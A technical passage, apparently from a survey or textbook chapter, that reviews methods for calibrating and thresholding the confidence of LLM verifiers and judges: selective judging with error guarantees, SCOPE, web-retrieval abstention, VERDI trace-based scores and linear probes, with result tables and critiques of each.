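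The two kinds of wrong verdict may also differ in severity. Suppose that accepting an invalid solution carries a loss of 10, discarding a valid one a loss of 2, and a reliable check a loss of 1. If q is the probability that the solution is valid, the system should accept it when q is above 0.9, discard it when q is below 0.5, and otherwise send it to a person to check. A verbal rating with only a few distinct values may have no usable cut-off near 0.9 or 0.5.

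### Thresholds with a guarantee

*Selective judging* starts from a required level of agreement with people instead of from costs. The verifier gives a verdict only when its score is above a threshold λ, and otherwise abstains. Jung and colleagues choose λ so that

P(verdict matches the human label | score ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The user sets both numbers. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the verdicts above the threshold agree with people at least 90% of the time, unless the user was unlucky in the labelled cases used to set the threshold. That happens at most one time in ten.

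The software starts with a very high threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step it counts how many verdicts on the labelled cases are accepted and how many of those are wrong. It then computes an upper limit on the true error rate from the binomial distribution, and stops before that limit exceeds α. With α and δ both at 0.1, a threshold passes if 22 labelled cases are accepted with no errors, or 100 with at most five. The permitted share of errors moves closer to α as the labelled set grows, reaching about 8% at 500 accepted cases.

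Jung and colleagues tested the method on comparisons of summaries, with 500 labelled cases and a target of 90% agreement. They repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Rule | Cases judged | Splits that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, raw score of at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, observed error just below 10% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
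| Three models in turn, with the guarantee | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The third rule shows why the margin matters. It judged about as many cases as the guaranteed method but missed the target in more than half of the splits, because an observed error rate just below 10% often means a true rate just above it.

#### What the guarantee assumes

The labelled cases must be drawn independently from the same distribution as the future cases. To test a mild violation, Jung and colleagues set the threshold on replies from some chatbots and applied it to replies from others. The target still held in more than 90% of runs, though the system judged slightly fewer cases. This suggests that a threshold can work for similar new chatbots, but it is little evidence that one would work for a new task or a generator trained to score well with the verifier.

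The score doesn't have to be calibrated, because the procedure uses it only to rank cases. A better ranking lets the system judge more cases at the same level of agreement. Jung and colleagues get their score by prompting the model five times with different examples of human preferences and averaging the probabilities. For GPT-4 on one chatbot benchmark, this score had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the plain token probability.

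The guarantee covers the accepted verdicts as a group. A verifier that agrees with people on 95% of chat questions and 60% of mathematics questions would still reach 91.5% overall if nine in ten accepted cases were chat. The guarantee is also about agreement with the majority human label, which may be wrong or disputed. People agreed with each other less on the cases where the system abstained (0.82, versus 0.90 on the cases it judged), so sending those cases to a single person may not settle them.

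A threshold that guarantees a limit on the error rate does not necessarily minimize the expected cost. Suppose a system accepts 90 verdicts that each have a 0.99 chance of being right and 20 that each have a 0.6 chance. It will make about nine errors in 110, which is within a 10% limit. But with the costs from the earlier example, accepting each of the 20 less certain verdicts costs 4 on average, while checking it would cost 1.

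#### Later versions

SCOPE, the method from Badshah and colleagues, gives a weaker guarantee that lets the system judge more cases. It keeps the error rate among accepted verdicts at or below α on average over possible labelled sets, so a particular user's threshold can miss the target more often. It requires only that the labelled and new cases be *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. The rule is

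errors − α × accepted cases ≤ −1

With α = 0.1, this allows nine errors in 100 accepted cases, compared with five under the stricter rule. In tests with four verifiers on three benchmarks, the average error was between 9.7% and 9.9%, and the system judged between 25% and 98% of the cases. Accepting every verdict with a raw confidence above 0.9 missed the 10% target in 11 of the 12 combinations, with error rates as high as 25%.

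Both methods compare pairs of replies, whereas the verifier in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) judges whether a single answer to a factual question is true. If it is uncertain, it searches the web and judges the answer again, with a second threshold for the new verdict. On one set of questions with an error limit of 20%, searching raised the share of cases that Qwen3-8B could judge from 7% to 82%. At a limit of 5%, no verifier could judge more than 21% of the cases in any question set.

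Their proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main method searches for the best pair on the labelled data, which makes a lucky result more likely. They also describe a version that corrects for the search, but it can require many more error-free acceptances. With 1,000 labelled cases, there may be a million pairs to try, and the correction then raises the minimum for a 20% error limit from 14 to 76. The published error rates are averages over 100 splits, so they don't show whether the limit held in 95% of them, as intended. The labels in the main results also came from another language model, which compared each answer with a reference.

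Web pages change, so new cases could stop resembling the labelled ones. When the researchers repeated the searches three months later, many of the top results were different. The average error rates still stayed below their limits, and the share of cases judged changed by at most six percentage points.

Best-of-N selection is harder because the verifier has to choose among many candidates. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that higher confidence then becomes a poor sign of agreement with people. They compared pairs of thresholds and counted how often the stricter one gave lower agreement. When Qwen2.5-72B chose among summaries, this happened in 14% of pairs with five candidates and 34% with 20. A figure of 50% would mean that confidence had no relation to agreement.

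One method first picks a shortlist that contains the preferred reply with probability at least 1 − α, then chooses from it only if the leading candidate is far enough ahead. The second step has its own error limit ε, so overall agreement is at least (1 − ε)(1 − α). If both limits are 10%, the method guarantees only 81% agreement. This guarantee also assumes that the shortlist doesn't miss the preferred reply more often when the verifier is more confident. The method's developers support this assumption with experiments, but it is not part of the usual theory.

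Two other papers extend the approach to different kinds of verifier. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) combines the votes of several models before applying the threshold. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives a guarantee for verdicts on individual agent runs.

### VERDI: a score from the verifier's own checks

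Recalibration can't improve a ranking, so a user whose score ranks poorly needs a different source of information. VERDI, the method from Qi and colleagues, uses the reasoning trace. In a single call, the model lists the claims in a text, checks each against the source document and combines the results into a verdict. This prompt alone raised accuracy from 80.5% to 88.1% on one of Indeed's checks, which tests whether claims about a job seeker are supported.

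Software then computes three signals from the trace: the share of steps that agree with the final verdict, the share of claims on the majority side, and the share of quoted text that appears in the source. It adds four counts (words, hedging words, negations and quotations) and combines all seven with a logistic regression, which is Platt scaling with several inputs.

The table gives the AUROC for GPT-4.1-mini. The first three rows are public tests that compare summaries or claims with news articles, Wikipedia and biomedical abstracts. The other rows are Indeed's internal checks, which are the only ones with a verbal rating for comparison.

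| Test | Token probability | Verbal rating | VERDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.371 | | 0.717 |
| FEVER | 0.523 | | 0.737 |
| SciFact | 0.511 | | 0.910 |
| Claims present | 0.912 | 0.851 | 0.806 |
| Claims accurate | 0.716 | 0.632 | 0.825 |
| Skills relevant | 0.840 | 0.610 | 0.877 |
| Overpromising | 0.602 | 0.735 | 0.459 |

VERDI did best when the verifier had to compare facts with a document. It did worse than chance on overpromising, which is more a matter of tone.

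The comparison is uneven because Qi and colleagues fitted VERDI to labels but used the other two scores as they were. They tested VERDI only on examples left out of each fit, so its figures are not inflated. They argue that Platt scaling wouldn't help the token probabilities, since at least 99.4% of them were above 0.999. That can't be quite right, because the token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.371, and constant scores would have 0.5. A fit with a negative slope would reverse the ranking and raise the AUROC to about 0.63, still below VERDI's 0.717. For Qwen3.5-27B on the same test, the reversed token score would reach about 0.675, above VERDI's 0.637.

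Without the three signals, the simple counts scored 0.843 on the internal data, slightly higher than the 0.832 for all seven features together. On FEVER, the counts alone scored 0.690, compared with 0.750 for the full set.

The share of agreeing steps has a more basic problem. It can be low even when the verdict is right, because one serious fault can justify rejecting an otherwise sound solution. Suppose a verifier confirms that the odd-number solution correctly adds the numbers, identifies the squares and gives the total, then finds that three cases don't prove the general claim. "Not valid" is the right verdict, but only one of the four steps agrees with it. The share can also be high when the verdict is wrong, if the verifier consistently misreads the evidence. On FEVER, in 59% of the wrong verdicts, at least 80% of the steps agreed with the verdict.

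VERDI's fitted weights also perform worse on a dataset they weren't fitted to. Weights fitted to Indeed's data had an AUROC of 0.517 on SummEval, compared with 0.662 for weights fitted to SummEval.

### Linear probes

A *linear probe* estimates confidence from the verifier's hidden states instead of its text. Radharapu and colleagues at Meta take the hidden state at the last token, from a layer near the middle of the model, and compute a weighted sum of its values. They clip the result to between 0 and 1 and use it as the probability that the verdict is right. They train only the weights of the sum, on 4,000 labelled verdicts, to minimise the Brier score of the probe's estimates. They also prompt the verifier to express any doubts while it reasons, so that the hidden state can reflect them.

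The table gives the range of expected calibration error (ECE) for six verifiers from the Llama and Qwen families. The probe needs about a tenth as much computation as the agreement rate, which comes from ten samples.

| Test | Verbal rating | Agreement rate | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, same source as training | 0.07–0.21 | 0.11–0.26 | 0.02–0.08 |
| Preferences, same source as training | 0.12–0.20 | 0.07–0.31 | 0.04–0.09 |
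| JudgeBench, new | 0.11–0.26 | 0.11–0.26 | 0.05–0.14 |
| RewardBench, new | 0.01–0.08 | 0.03–0.25 | 0.07–0.19 |

The probe was better calibrated than the verbal rating for all six verifiers on JudgeBench and worse for all six on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues explain that the probe is too cautious on such an easy benchmark. This looks like the shift in base rates described above. Eight verifiers, including these six, were right 86% of the time on average on RewardBench, but only 63% of the time on the preference data that made up half of the training set. The researchers see the caution as an advantage where errors have serious consequences, but it would also send many correct verdicts to people unnecessarily. A few hundred labels from the new task could probably correct much of this excess caution.

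Probes improved calibration much more than they improved ranking. On JudgeBench, the probe's AUROC was higher than the verbal rating's for six of seven verifiers, but by 0.02 or less for five of those six. It was slightly lower for the seventh, GPT-OSS-20B. Radharapu and colleagues didn't recalibrate the verbal ratings with the same 4,000 labels before comparing calibration errors. Since the two scores rank verdicts about equally well, Platt scaling of the ratings might have closed much of the gap in calibration error without access to hidden states.
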